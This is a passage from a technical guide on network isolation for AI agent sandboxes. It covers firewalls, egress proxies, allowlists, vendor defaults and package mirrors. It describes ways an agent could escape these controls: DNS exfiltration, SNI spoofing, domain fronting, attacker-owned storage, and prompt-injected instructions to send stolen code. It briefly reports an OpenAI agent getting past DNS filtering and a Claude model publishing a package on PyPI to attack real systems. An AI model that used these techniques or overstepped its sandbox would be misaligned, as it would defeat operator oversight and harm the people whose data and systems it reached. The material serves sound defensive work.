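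An internal network still leaves several openings. Docker provides a DNS server inside each container, and an agent can hide data in the names it looks up. The agent can also connect to any open port on the proxy's container and to anything later attached to the same network. It may reach services on the host machine too, because Linux applies separate firewall rules to traffic it forwards and traffic addressed to the machine itself. Firewall rules for IPv4 have no effect on IPv6 traffic.

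simedw closes these gaps with a firewall on the host. For each sandbox, it forwards new connections to exactly one address and port, those of the proxy. It drops all traffic that uses UDP, the protocol for most DNS queries, and ICMP, the protocol behind `ping`, which can also carry hidden data. A separate rule protects the host, and IPv6 is off. The firewall also caps each sandbox's bandwidth, so one runaway agent can't use up the whole connection.

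These rules run outside the sandbox. INNOQ describes a similar firewall inside the virtual machine. Its rules disappeared whenever the machine restarted, so a service reloads them, and a warning flashes in the terminal if loading fails. INNOQ also warns that only the administrator account should be able to edit the firewall's files, since an agent that could change them could open the network. According to Docker's *AI governance*, Docker avoids this problem by enforcing its rules outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change them.

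OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software for agents, removes the network where it can. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, a virtual machine in OpenShell has no network device. For Docker containers, OpenShell switches off networking and sends requests to the proxy through a private channel on the same machine. An agent can't bypass the proxy by ignoring the proxy variables, because it has no network card to send packets through. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, the protection is less certain because it depends on a network plugin that the operator supplies. NVIDIA advises operators to check that the plugin blocks traffic as intended.

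### What each layer can see

Once the proxy is the only exit, the operator has to choose rules for it based on how much of each request a control can read.

| Control | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| IP rule | The destination's address and port | Which site the client wants, if several share the address |
| DNS filter | The name the client looks up | Connections to an address the client already knows |
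| Server-name filter | The host name the client gives when encryption starts | The host named in the encrypted request |
| Proxy without decryption | The host and port the client asks for | The page, the method and the contents |
| Decrypting proxy | The host, page, method, headers and contents | Data hidden in a request that looks legitimate |

IP rules work well when the only permitted destination is the operator's own proxy or mirror, which has a fixed address, but they are unreliable for public sites. Large hosting networks serve many sites from the same addresses and change those addresses without notice. INNOQ's author stopped approving individual addresses because it was impossible to tell which domains they belonged to.

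A DNS filter resolves only permitted domain names. It is easy to set up, but a program that already has a server's IP address can bypass it by connecting directly. OpenAI reported that on 20 September 2026 one of its agents got past DNS filtering during a training run, which is evidence that one layer of protection is not enough.

Without a filter, DNS can leak data much as a GET request can, even if the firewall blocks every other connection. Suppose a program looks up `tulip42.example.com`, where `tulip42` is a password. The local DNS server can't answer the query, so it passes it on until it reaches the server responsible for example.com, whose owner can then read the password. INNOQ's firewall permits DNS queries to any server, and the author lists this among the remaining fixes. simedw's sandbox has no DNS. It gets the proxy's address from a local file, and the proxy looks up every other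 name. Some tools need an extra setting to leave these lookups to the proxy.

When a client opens a TLS connection, the encrypted connection behind HTTPS, it normally sends the server name in readable form so that a server with several sites can present the right certificate. But the client can send any name. If it connects to an attacker's address and sends pypi.org as the server name, a filter that checks only the name will let the connection through.

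A proxy that looks up the name itself prevents this version of the trick, because it connects to the real pypi.org. It does not prevent domain fronting, in which the client names a permitted site when it connects, then asks for a different site on the same hosting network in the encrypted request. Docker warns that domain fronting may get around its filters, though the technique works only on hosting networks that accept the mismatch. OpenShell's proxy guards against it by decrypting the request and checking that the two names match.

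When pip uses a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic, it first sends the line `CONNECT pypi.org:443`. The proxy checks the name and port against its rules, opens a connection to PyPI, and then copies encrypted data in both directions. A developer writing for INNOQ does this with Squid, a widely used proxy, which accepts only CONNECT requests to port 443 for domains listed in a text file. The file has 12 entries, including the registries for npm and Gradle, and has rarely needed changes. This is a good result for a simple design, though it comes from one developer's work on a limited range of projects.

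### Checking the address behind a name

A proxy that enforces an allowlist of domain names also needs to check the address each name resolves to. The proxy can usually reach the operator's internal network, which the sandbox can't. If a permitted name resolves to an internal address, the agent can reach that address through the proxy. This is a form of server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which a client makes a server fetch an address the client can't reach itself.

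A common target is 169.254.169.254, where a virtual machine on Amazon's cloud can get temporary credentials for its own account. simedw's proxy rejects any name that resolves to this or any other non-public address. If a name passes, the proxy connects to the same address it checked, because an attacker who controls the name's DNS record could otherwise return a harmless address for the check and an internal one for the connection, a technique known as DNS rebinding.

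A strict version of this check would also block an internal package mirror. NVIDIA therefore allows a private address if the operator's policy lists the exact host name, but a wildcard such as `*.example.com` isn't enough. Some addresses, including 169.254.169.254, stay blocked regardless of the policy.

### Why a GET-only rule needs decryption

The malicious bug report in OpenAI's example contains a command that sends a POST request to httpbin.org. Suppose an operator has put httpbin.org on the allowlist but wants to permit only GET requests. With a proxy that doesn't decrypt, the attack goes as follows:

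1. curl sends the proxy `CONNECT httpbin.org:443`.
2. The proxy finds the host on its list and opens the connection.
3. curl and httpbin.org agree on encryption keys, which the proxy doesn't have.
4. curl sends `POST /post` and the stolen code change through the encrypted tunnel.

HTTPS GET and POST requests to the same site begin with the same CONNECT line, and the proxy can't read anything after it. The amount of data might offer a clue, but a GET request with a long address can be larger than a short POST. The proxy can refuse the tunnel, allow it without enforcing the method limit, or decrypt it. Any product that limits methods on HTTPS sites while keeping those sites usable must therefore read the traffic somewhere.

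Rules about particular pages also require decrypting traffic. The firewall in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents in automated jobs, normally filters by domain. To permit only some URLs on github.com, the user has to turn on decryption, which GitHub's *Network Permissions* calls "SSL bump".

A decrypting proxy uses one encrypted connection to the client and another to the real site. It presents the client with its own certificate for httpbin.org, signed by a private certificate authority that the operator has configured the sandbox to trust. The proxy can then read the request, apply its rules, and send the request on to the site. simedw does this with mitmproxy, an open-source program that creates a certificate for each host when a client first requests that host.

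Decryption makes it possible to restrict HTTP methods, but the operator still has to turn the restriction on. OpenShell decrypts HTTPS traffic by default but allows every method and page on a permitted host unless the policy contains request rules. Even with such rules, the default "audit" mode logs violations but still forwards the requests. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode to learn what the agent needs, then changing to "enforce".

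A sample policy in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* shows how easy it is to forget to turn on enforcement. Its entry for GitHub's API is read-only (GET, HEAD and OPTIONS) and enforced. The entry for the npm registry is also read-only but has no enforcement setting, so under NVIDIA's documented default, the proxy would log an attempt to publish a package to npm and let it through.

### What decryption costs

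The most common problem is certificate errors. Programs keep their lists of trusted authorities in different places, so the operator has to configure each program to trust the new authority. simedw sets five environment variables for this and OpenShell sets six, with only four in common. If the operator misses a variable, the programs that depend on it fail to connect.

An agent may respond by turning off certificate checks, for example by adding `verify=False` to a Python program. simedw points out that this may not break the sandbox but can end up in the code the agent writes. The finished program would then accept a false certificate when it ran on the company's servers.

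Some programs accept only one certificate for their server, a practice called pinning, and will reject the proxy's certificate even when everything else is set up correctly. The operator then has to leave traffic to that host undecrypted or do without the program. Docker's proxy still checks the domain and port of undecrypted traffic, but it can't detect domain fronting or add credentials to requests.

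Decryption also lets the proxy read everything the sandbox sends, including passwords. Anyone who steals the certificate authority's private key could impersonate any website to a sandbox that trusts that authority. OpenShell limits this danger by creating a separate, temporary authority for each sandbox.

The proxy also becomes more complicated, and the agent controls much of the data the proxy has to process. Marc Brooker of Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes the risk in Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, which covers a sandbox that AWS has released in preview. He says that more code means more opportunities for bugs, and that a bug in the proxy could let an agent bypass the policy.

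INNOQ's setup avoids decryption because of the certificates it requires, which seems reasonable for a short list of hosts that only serve files. For a host with many uses, decryption is often worthwhile, partly because it lets the operator keep credentials out of the sandbox. simedw gives each sandbox a placeholder instead of a real API key (the password a program uses for an online service), and the proxy substitutes the real key in outgoing requests.

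A rule that permits api.anthropic.com allows requests with any API key, so injected instructions could include the attacker's own key and tell the agent to upload files to the attacker's account. Replacing the key in every request at the proxy should also stop this attack, because the files would go to the operator's account instead.

### Entries that permit too much

An allowlist entry names a host, but the operator usually has a narrower purpose in mind. The example project needs one repository from github.com. Allowing the whole site also lets the agent read every other public repository, including ones that contain malicious instructions or the answers to a test. The agent can also write to GitHub if it has a credential that permits it, and an attacker could include one in the malicious instructions.

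Shared storage is worse because the entry `*.amazonaws.com` on Anthropic's default allowlist also permits traffic to a server that an attacker can rent from AWS for very little money.

GitLab's optional list is narrower, covering only some AWS services, but it includes `*.s3.amazonaws.com`. S3 is Amazon's storage service, so the agent could still upload data to a stranger's account. GitLab warns that the list could allow exfiltration and leaves it off by default. Docker's "Balanced" list has a similar entry for Microsoft's storage service, according to Docker's *Local policy*.

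A host that accepts uploads is more dangerous than one that only serves files. An attacker can open a file uploaded to a storage service, but would need PyPI's logs to read data hidden in requests to files.pythonhosted.org. Anthropic's default list also includes Datadog and Honeycomb, which collect monitoring data from their customers' software. An attacker with an account at either company could give the agent a key and read whatever it sent.

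The same entry can also mean different things in different products. In GitHub's firewalls, `pypi.org` covers all of its subdomains, including upload.pypi.org, where developers publish packages. In an earlier version of Docker's sandboxes, `pypi.org` matched only that exact host, and `*.pypi.org` matched the subdomains but not pypi.org itself. An administrator who copied a list from one product to another could therefore block installations or permit uploads without noticing. Permitting uploads is a risk because, in Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems by publishing a package on PyPI.

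One remedy is to allow only part of a site. The firewall for GitHub's Copilot agent supports this by accepting web addresses as well as domains. In GitHub's example, a rule for `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` covers that folder and everything under it, but not `project-2`.

Anthropic's dedicated GitHub proxy instead serves API requests only for repositories that the user has attached to the session. It also blocks source archive downloads from any other repository, even a public one, so the example project couldn't get `page-tools` as an archive unless the user attached its repository. Individual files from public repositories are still available through raw.githubusercontent.com, which is on the default allowlist.

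### Rules for programs and for past actions

OpenShell can restrict which programs contact a host. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI coding agent to only specific package registries?* (2026) gives a policy that lets pip and uv, another Python package manager, contact PyPI's two hosts. Other programs, such as curl, can't contact those hosts.

OpenShell records a hash of each permitted program the first time it runs and blocks the program's connections if the file has changed since. An agent therefore can't get network access by replacing pip with its own program after pip's first run. The check offers no protection if the file is already malicious when it first runs.

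Interpreted languages weaken the distinction between programs. npm is a JavaScript program that runs in Node.js, and NVIDIA's sample policy for the npm registry lists both npm and Node.js. Any script that the agent runs with Node.js can then also contact the registry. Similarly, pip is a Python program, so an operator who permits the Python interpreter so that pip can connect gives every Python script the same access.

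A rule can also match a process by the program that started it, so code that a package runs during installation may inherit the package manager's access. That access covers only the registry, so a malicious package could still download more packages, but it couldn't do what the litellm release did and send credentials to an arbitrary server.

Operators can also use one proxy to apply different rules to different tasks. simedw's proxy requires a short-lived token that identifies the run and its permissions. The agent can read its own token, but doing so gives it no additional access.

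None of these rules depends on what the agent has already done. Strands Box keeps a shared history of the agent's commands, tool calls and network requests, and its rules can refer to that history. For example, an operator can block outbound web requests once the agent has read a file from a folder of customer data. This comes close to a direct defence against the lethal trifecta, because an agent that has read private data can no longer communicate externally. However, if the operator gives the agent direct access to a file, the policy engine doesn't record in the history when the agent reads it.

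### Defaults in current products

The table compares the defaults documented by OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub, GitLab, Docker and NVIDIA. The first three rows describe agents that run on the company's servers, and the Docker row describes sandboxes on the user's computer.

| Product | What the agent can contact by default | Public package registries by default | What custom rules can specify | Main exceptions |
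|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Nothing on the internet | No | Domains and methods | Setup scripts have full access |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's list of common development hosts | Yes | Domains | GitHub and some connected tools use separate routes |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub and a recommended list | Yes | Domains and parts of sites | The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool |
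| GitLab Duo | GitLab's own services and local hosts | No | Domains to allow or block | No limits apply if the sandbox can't start, unless an administrator has made it compulsory |
| Docker sandboxes | Depends on the preset the user chooses | Yes under "Balanced" and "Open", no under "Locked Down" | Domains, addresses and ports | None for UDP or ICMP, which are always blocked |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Only what the policy lists | Only if the policy lists them | Programs, hosts, ports, methods and pages | Rules on methods and pages only log violations until the operator enforces them |

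Codex has the strictest default after setup, while Claude Code and Copilot are designed more for convenience. Anthropic's list includes binaries.prisma.sh, which OpenAI's lacks, so the example project can install all of Prisma without any changes.

GitHub's firewall doesn't cover servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to give agents extra tools, so an agent with a blocked shell could still reach the internet through one of those tools. GitHub also acknowledges that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall. In Claude Code, connected MCP tools communicate through Anthropic's servers, so the environment's allowlist doesn't limit them either. An operator who wants a closed environment has to turn off the MCP tools as well as the network.

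A strict default can make a product unusable at first. Docker's "Locked Down" preset blocks traffic even to the agent's model provider. OpenShell's standard policy works immediately with Claude Code, but NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* tells Codex users to write their own complete policy. When an agent requests an unlisted host, OpenShell blocks the request and shows it to the operator, who can approve it. The approval lasts as long as the sandbox does, so a host approved for one download stays reachable for everything the agent does later.

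The products also differ in who can loosen the rules. By default, a repository's administrators can add hosts to Copilot's allowlist, although the organisation's owners can forbid this. GitLab has a strict mode in which projects can block more domains but can't permit any. In Docker, an organisation's policy replaces the user's own rules entirely.

Defaults can also differ between versions of one product. In early 2026, Docker's local sandboxes allowed all traffic except to private networks, local addresses and cloud credential services. Users now choose a preset before the first run. Docker also runs sandboxes on its own servers, and its *Manage cloud network policy* warns that these don't inherit the rules on the user's computer. The hosted sandboxes now block all traffic by default, but according to Docker, accounts that predate this change still allow all traffic. Two colleagues without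 custom rules could therefore have opposite settings.

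## Choosing and configuring a package mirror

With a package mirror, the environment needs only one permitted address for its packages. It can install Beautiful Soup 4.12.3, the simplest dependency in the example project, from a pull-through cache, a synchronised mirror or a plain directory of approved files.

### A request to a pull-through cache

Artifactory, a package server from the company JFrog, offers pull-through caches under the name "remote repositories". An administrator enters the public registry's addresses in advance. JFrog's *Create a PyPI Smart Remote Repository* gives two defaults for PyPI, pypi.org for the listings and files.pythonhosted.org for the files, so the cache needs outbound access to both. When a sandbox runs `pip install beautifulsoup4==4.12.3`, the installation proceeds as follows:

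1. pip requests the listing for `beautifulsoup4` from the cache. The client has chosen the package name, and the administrator's settings determine the outside host.
2. If the cache has no recent copy of the listing, it requests one from pypi.org and stores it. It then gives pip a version whose file addresses lead back to the cache.
3. pip picks the wheel for version 4.12.3 and requests it from the cache.
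4. The cache downloads the wheel from files.pythonhosted.org, stores it and sends it to pip.
5. pip finds that Beautiful Soup depends on another library, `soupsieve`, and repeats the process.

The sandbox contacts only the cache. But if the cache is empty, this command makes the cache send at least four outside requests. The client chooses the packages and the timing of those requests. If a second sandbox runs the same command shortly afterwards, the cache sends no outside requests.

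JFrog's *Remote Repositories* stresses that a remote repository is a proxy rather than a mirror, because it fetches nothing in advance. Each file has two addresses. A request to the ordinary address makes Artifactory download the file if it isn't already stored, while a request to the address with `-cache` after the repository's name retrieves the file only if it is stored. Both addresses are on the same host, so a firewall that filters by host name can't allow one and block the other.

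Sonatype's Nexus Repository and the open-source server devpi can work in the same way. Google Cloud also offers, in preview, a "connector" that forwards every request to the public registry and stores nothing. It suits companies whose policies forbid caching, but it doesn't reduce the number of outside requests.

### A request to a synchronised mirror

Bandersnatch is an open-source program that copies all or a selected part of PyPI to a disk. The operator runs it on a timer. It first requests a list of the projects that have changed since its last run, using a serial number that PyPI updates with every change. It then retrieves the location and checksum of each file, downloads the files that the operator's filters permit, and writes new listing pages.

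Bandersnatch downloads packages to a directory, and an ordinary web server such as nginx serves them to clients. When pip requests the listing for Beautiful Soup, the web server returns a page from the disk with links to files on the same server. If the package isn't there, the server returns an error rather than fetching it from elsewhere. Clients can therefore get only the packages from the mirror that the operator configured Bandersnatch to download.

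According to Bandersnatch's *Mirror Configuration*, an operator can copy only the package listings and leave out the packages, in which case the links point to files.pythonhosted.org. Every download will then fail in a sandbox that permits only the mirror. If the operator fixes this by permitting files.pythonhosted.org, the agent can download any file on PyPI whose address it can find, including packages that the filters excluded.

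### A directory of approved files

The simplest mirror needs no server. Someone collects the packages on a connected machine and then copies the directory into the sandbox's image or attaches it to the sandbox as a read-only disk. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Package index mirrors and caches* describes the method, which for Beautiful Soup takes two commands:

```bash
# On a connected machine
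pip wheel --wheel-dir=/srv/approved beautifulsoup4==4.12.3

# In the sandbox
pip install --no-index --find-links=/srv/approved beautifulsoup4==4.12.3
```

On a connected machine, `pip wheel` saves Beautiful Soup and its dependencies to a directory, building a wheel for any package that comes only as source. In the sandbox, `--no-index` stops pip from contacting a registry, so the connected machine makes all the outside requests. The person who runs `pip wheel` chooses the packages, and the directory contains only the resulting files.

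The connected machine should have the same operating system, processor type and Python version as the sandbox, or pip may collect wheels that the sandbox can't use. It also shouldn't hold valuable credentials, because building a package from source runs that package's code.

A directory can include `page-tools`, the project's Git dependency, which no copy of PyPI contains. Running `pip wheel` on the library's Git address builds a wheel for it. The project's requirements must then list `page-tools==1.3.1` instead of the Git address, because otherwise pip will still try to contact GitHub. A package server that accepts private uploads also works. With devpi (2026), for example, a team can combine its own packages and all of PyPI in one index.

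### Which requests reach the outside world

The main security difference is that a pull-through cache contacts an outside host in response to client requests, and a synchronised mirror does not. The cache's administrator fixes the host, but the agent still influences the rest of the address and the timing of the requests, which is enough to leak small amounts of data.

A pull-through cache also needs a route to the internet, so an agent that takes over the cache gets that route too. The mirror in OpenAI's July 2026 incident had such a route.

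With a synchronised mirror, the operator can put the copying program and the web server on separate machines, and only the copying program needs internet access. An agent that took over the web server would not gain internet access from it. Most of this advantage is lost if both programs run on one machine. Bandersnatch can also list the new files from each run, so that the operator can carry them to an offline network on a USB drive or send them through a data diode, which passes data in only one direction.

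The same mirror software can often be set either to fetch missing packages from upstream or to serve only the files it has stored. An operator can fill an Artifactory cache by running trusted installations and then turn on the repository's "Offline" setting, after which it serves only stored files. devpi added an offline mode in 2016 that also removes missing files from the listings, so pip doesn't choose a version that the server can't supply. Anyone evaluating an environment therefore has to check the mirror's settings as well as the product's name.

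An operator who needs a live cache can at least limit what it fetches. Artifactory accepts patterns that include or exclude parts of a repository, so an agent can't use it to fetch any package it chooses from PyPI. These patterns don't apply to administrators, which is one reason not to give a sandbox an administrator's password.

### Storage and bandwidth

A full copy of PyPI needs tens of terabytes of space. PyPI listed the total size of its packages as 43.6 terabytes in August 2026, which would take about four days to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection at full speed. The copy would also keep growing. piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026) counted 8.2 million package versions in March, almost three times as many as in 2021.

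Much of this material is useless to most agents. Six projects whose names begin with `tf-nightly` contain daily test builds of the machine-learning library TensorFlow and take up about 1.8 terabytes, or 4% of the total. Bandersnatch can filter packages by name, platform, size and number of versions, or copy only the ones in a project's requirements file.

Filters can also remove useful packages or versions. The example project specifies Beautiful Soup 4.12.3, so a mirror that keeps only the latest releases will eventually lack that version. A limit on project size would save space but might exclude PyTorch, a very common machine-learning library whose files on PyPI total 271 gigabytes.

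A pull-through cache stores only what clients have requested. Velodex's *From bandersnatch* argues that most mirrors serve a set of packages thousands of times smaller than PyPI. Velodex is a newer package server that competes with Bandersnatch, so its developers have an interest in saying this, but they still recommend Bandersnatch when a policy requires every package to be available offline from the start.

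The following illustrative example shows how much outside traffic a mirror saves. Suppose 1,000 environments each install the same 500 megabytes of packages.

| Arrangement | Downloaded from outside | Stored on the mirror | Sent from the mirror to the environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mirror | 500 GB | Nothing | Nothing |
| Shared pull-through cache, empty at first | About 500 MB | About 500 MB | 500 GB |
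| Synchronised mirror with only these packages | About 500 MB | About 500 MB | 500 GB |
| Full copy of PyPI | 43.6 TB, plus updates | 43.6 TB | 500 GB |

The initial download of a full copy uses as much outside traffic as about 87 such batches run without a mirror. An operator would therefore choose a full copy for its isolation and range of packages, since only a very large operation would save bandwidth.

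A cache saves more when the environments share more of their packages. If 1,000 environments share 400 megabytes and each needs another 100 megabytes of its own, the cache downloads about 100 gigabytes. If they all start at once, it may also download the same file repeatedly, because some caches fetch a file separately for each request that arrives before the first download finishes. Running one installation in advance avoids this.

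The mirror's network connection can become the bottleneck. Sending 500 gigabytes takes at least 6 minutes 40 seconds at 10 gigabits per second, and more than an hour at 1 gigabit per second. An operator who starts large batches may need several copies of the mirror, or may prefer to put the most common packages in the image.

### Delays before new versions appear

A pull-through cache reuses its stored listings for a while, so a new version may not appear immediately. Artifactory's default is two hours, according to JFrog's *Smart Remote Repositories*. devpi introduced a 30-minute period in 2015. Sonatype's *Understanding Caching Configuration* gives a default of 1,440 minutes for Nexus, so a version released just after the last check can stay invisible for a day. Administrators can shorten these periods, but the cache will then make more outside requests.

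Caches also store failed lookups. If Artifactory can't find a file on the public registry, it returns the same "not found" error for the next 30 minutes without checking again. An agent that requests a package just before it is published may therefore keep getting the error after the package is available. Both Artifactory and Nexus let an administrator clear old listings by hand, and in Nexus this also clears the stored failures.

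A synchronised mirror's delay depends on how often the operator runs the copying program. velodex's developers say Bandersnatch can be up to about an hour behind PyPI. A directory of approved files doesn't change until somebody adds to it. Some delay can be useful, and a cooldown deliberately imposes one by requiring a waiting period before a new version may be installed.

When the public registry is down, a synchronised mirror keeps working, but a pull-through cache can supply only what it has already stored. After repeated connection errors, Artifactory treats the registry as offline for five minutes by default before retrying.

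A directory or a small synchronised mirror is usually better for an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks, because the operator can find out in advance which packages the tasks need. A coding product that must support any customer's project may need a pull-through cache.

### Pointing package managers at the mirror

Each package manager needs its own setting. The examples below use an invented server, packages.example.com. The paths after the host name vary between mirror products.

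**Python.** JFrog's *PyPI Repositories* describes the settings for pip and uv. uv doesn't read pip's configuration file, so an environment with both tools needs both settings:

```ini
# pip: ~/.pip/pip.conf
[global]
index-url = https://packages.example.com/pypi/simple
```

```toml
# uv: ~/.config/uv/uv.toml
[[index]]
name = "internal"
url = "https://packages.example.com/pypi/simple"
default = true
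```

pip's `index-url` replaces PyPI, while the similar `extra-index-url` adds a second source and leaves PyPI in use. In uv, `default = true` makes the mirror replace PyPI. Without that line, uv looks in the mirror first and then tries PyPI.

A uv lockfile can also cause downloads to bypass the mirror. According to devpi's changelog, uv sometimes downloads a file directly from the address in the lockfile, without requesting the listing. If a developer created the lockfile with PyPI as the source, it contains addresses on files.pythonhosted.org, which the sandbox may block.

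**JavaScript and Go.** npm reads the registry's address from a file called `.npmrc` or from an environment variable, as Varnish Software's *Accelerate Sonatype Nexus with Varnish Virtual Registry* shows. Go uses an environment variable:

```bash
# npm
export NPM_CONFIG_REGISTRY=https://packages.example.com/npm/

# Go
export GOPROXY=https://packages.example.com/go
```

Go's default `GOPROXY` ends with `direct`, which makes Go fetch code from its original host, such as github.com, if the proxy doesn't have it. The setting above omits `direct`, so if a module is missing, the mirror returns an error and Go doesn't try to contact GitHub.

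**Rust, Java and system packages.** Cargo is Rust's package manager, Maven is a build tool for Java, and apt installs system software on Debian and Ubuntu:

```toml
# Cargo: ~/.cargo/config.toml
[source.crates-io]
replace-with = "internal"

[source.internal]
registry = "sparse+https://packages.example.com/cargo/index/"
```

```xml
<!-- Maven: ~/.m2/settings.xml -->
<settings>
  <mirrors>
    <mirror>
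      <id>internal</id>
      <mirrorOf>*</mirrorOf>
      <url>https://packages.example.com/maven/</url>
    </mirror>
  </mirrors>
</settings>
```

```text
# apt on Ubuntu 24.04: /etc/apt/sources.list.d/ubuntu.sources
Types: deb
URIs: https://packages.example.com/ubuntu
Suites: noble noble-updates noble-security
Components: main universe
Signed-By: /usr/share/keyrings/ubuntu-archive-keyring.gpg
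```

Cargo's index includes a file that gives the download address. As with PyPI's listings, the mirror has to replace that address with its own, or Cargo will read the index from the mirror and then try to download packages from the public host. The asterisk in Maven's settings covers every repository that a project names, not just the main public registry. Apt contacts every source it finds, so the operator should edit or remove the existing entries rather than add a new file beside them.

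An agent can bypass any of these settings, for example by running `pip install --index-url https://pypi.org/simple` or editing the configuration file. Like the proxy variables, the settings are a convenience, so the firewall or egress proxy must still block the public registries.

If the mirror requires a password, JFrog's instructions for pip put it inside the address in `pip.conf`, where the agent can read it. The password should therefore permit downloads only. If the mirror holds nothing confidential, sandboxes can instead read it without a password.

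### How a mirror changes the list of permitted hosts

Claude Science, an Anthropic application for scientific analysis, adjusts its allowlist when an administrator sets up a mirror. It runs on the user's computer, where a local proxy limits which hosts Claude's analysis code can contact. Its environments use packages from PyPI and conda, a package system popular with scientists because it supplies software written in languages besides Python.

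Anthropic's *Network requirements* lists the effect of each mirror:

| Mirror | Hosts removed from the allowlist |
|---|---|
| Python | pypi.org, \*.pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org |
| conda | conda.anaconda.org, repo.anaconda.com, anaconda.org, \*.anaconda.org |

In each case, the application permits the mirror's host instead. GitHub, npm, \*.conda.io and the main R package sources stay on the list, so an organisation with both mirrors can still connect directly to several public sources. If an organisation manages the list centrally, Anthropic lets it turn off the R, npm and GitHub hosts separately.

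Removing the public hosts prevents a silent fallback to them. If the mirror's address is wrong, the installation fails with an error that names the mirror. If the application fell back to PyPI, the administrator might wrongly believe that every package was coming through the mirror. Users can add the public hosts back unless the organisation manages the list.

A mirror may need more than one permitted host. Some mirrors redirect file requests to a storage service, so an operator should check for redirects before relying on a single allowlist entry. In Claude Science, Anthropic permanently blocks Amazon storage addresses that put the name of the bucket (the customer's storage area) after the host name. A firewall that checks only host names couldn't distinguish the mirror's bucket from a stranger's at such an address. Anthropic recommends that the mirror serve the files itself or redirect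 to a host name that contains the bucket's name, which an administrator can then permit. Artifactory has a similar option that redirects clients to CloudFront, Amazon's content-delivery network.

When Claude Science builds an environment, it contacts the mirror directly and bypasses the company's outbound proxy, so administrators will find a record of these downloads only in the mirror's logs. A Python mirror alone is not enough for the first build, because the application creates its environments from conda packages and will keep trying to reach the public conda host.

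NVIDIA's OpenShell leaves it to the operator to replace public package hosts with a mirror. In the policy for PyPI, NVIDIA advises replacing pypi.org with the internal registry's host. The policy has a separate entry for files.pythonhosted.org, the public file server. If the operator forgets to remove that entry, pip and uv can still reach the server.

### What file hashes can and cannot prove

A client that downloads from a mirror needs a way to check that the files match those the registry published. The Python Enhancement Proposal that defines the format for package listings recommends ending each file's link with `#sha256=` followed by the file's hash. The Python Packaging User Guide also recommends a separate hash for each package's metadata file.

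As with a public registry, the hashes in a mirror's listing don't protect against whoever controls the server. The hashes in a lockfile do, but only if its author obtained them from somewhere other than the mirror. If the author created the lockfile through a mirror that already held an altered wheel, the lockfile contains that wheel's hash, and every later installation will pass the check.

Hash checking is also easy to leave incomplete. By default, uv checks the hashes it has and ignores missing ones, according to its source file *hash.rs*. The `--require-hashes` option makes hashes compulsory in both uv and pip. pip's documentation recommends combining it with `--only-binary :all:`, which rejects source distributions and so avoids running their build programs.

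The pip guide in Debian's *repeatable-installs.md* presents hash checking as a labour-saving alternative to a private index of approved packages. This makes sense for the guide's example of an automated server deployment, where a fixed script always runs pip with the same options. Hash checking is a weaker substitute when an agent chooses its own commands, because the agent can run pip without it, so the mirror has to enforce the limit to approved packages.

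A wheel built locally from source with `pip wheel` has a hash that isn't in PyPI's listing, so an installer using a lockfile created from PyPI will reject it. The operator has to record the new hash, which shows only that the file hasn't changed since the operator built it.

Go and apt have checks that don't require trusting the mirror. Go normally compares the hash of a module it hasn't used before with a public database at sum.golang.org. The operator must permit that host or use a mirror that relays the database's responses. With apt, the distribution's developers sign a file that contains the hashes of the package lists, and these lists contain the hashes of the packages. A mirror can copy the signed file, but apt will detect any package the mirror alters.

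These checks don't guarantee that the client has the latest version, because a mirror can withhold an update and supply an older file with a valid hash. Hashes also don't cover anything a package itself downloads, so the hash of Prisma's npm package doesn't cover the compiled file it downloads.

A package with a matching hash can still be unsafe to install. PyPI computes the hash of whatever a developer uploads, so the malicious litellm release would have passed the check. A mirror that copied the release would have delivered it to every environment that requested it.

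## Deciding which packages and versions the mirror serves

Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews a first upload. A mirror that copies everything therefore copies malware too. An operator can filter the mirror by package name, release age, release contents or a fixed cutoff date. A filter that keeps out new malware may still let an agent download the answer to its test, so the choice depends on which harm the operator wants to prevent.

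### Malicious versions of trusted packages

On 15 September 2025 the security company Socket disclosed Shai-Hulud, a self-replicating worm that was spreading through npm packages. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported in its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) that the malware searched each machine for credentials, especially GitHub tokens and keys for cloud services, and sent them to the attacker. It then used stolen credentials to publish infected versions of other packages. The CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 500 affected packages, including some from the security company CrowdStrike. A second campaign under the same name infected more than 800 packages, using scripts that npm runs before it installs a package.

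On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library, from its lead maintainer's npm account. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that one of them, 0.30.4, belonged to an older line of releases. A project that had stayed on that line could also have installed the malware.

Registries usually remove malicious releases quickly. Willison (2025) writes in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* that someone often notices an attack within a few hours. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026, with 41 malicious releases of 15 packages. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, which implies that the registries removed those within about a day. But even an hour online can be enough, as with the package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI.

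A pull-through cache can keep serving a malicious version after the upstream registry removes it. Suppose Nexus refreshes a listing just after a malicious version appears on PyPI, and an agent installs that version. If PyPI removes it two hours later, the cached listing may still include it for another 22 hours under Nexus's default settings, and the agent's install has already saved the file to the cache's disk. An operator who hears of an attack should delete the affected files from the mirror rather than wait for the listing to refresh.

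### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes make up package names, so an agent may try to install a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register such a name, upload malware under it and wait for a model to suggest it again. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024 invented package names. They generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the package names in them against lists of real packages. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the package names they gave, and open-source models invented 21.7%. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names, 81% of which were each produced by only one model.

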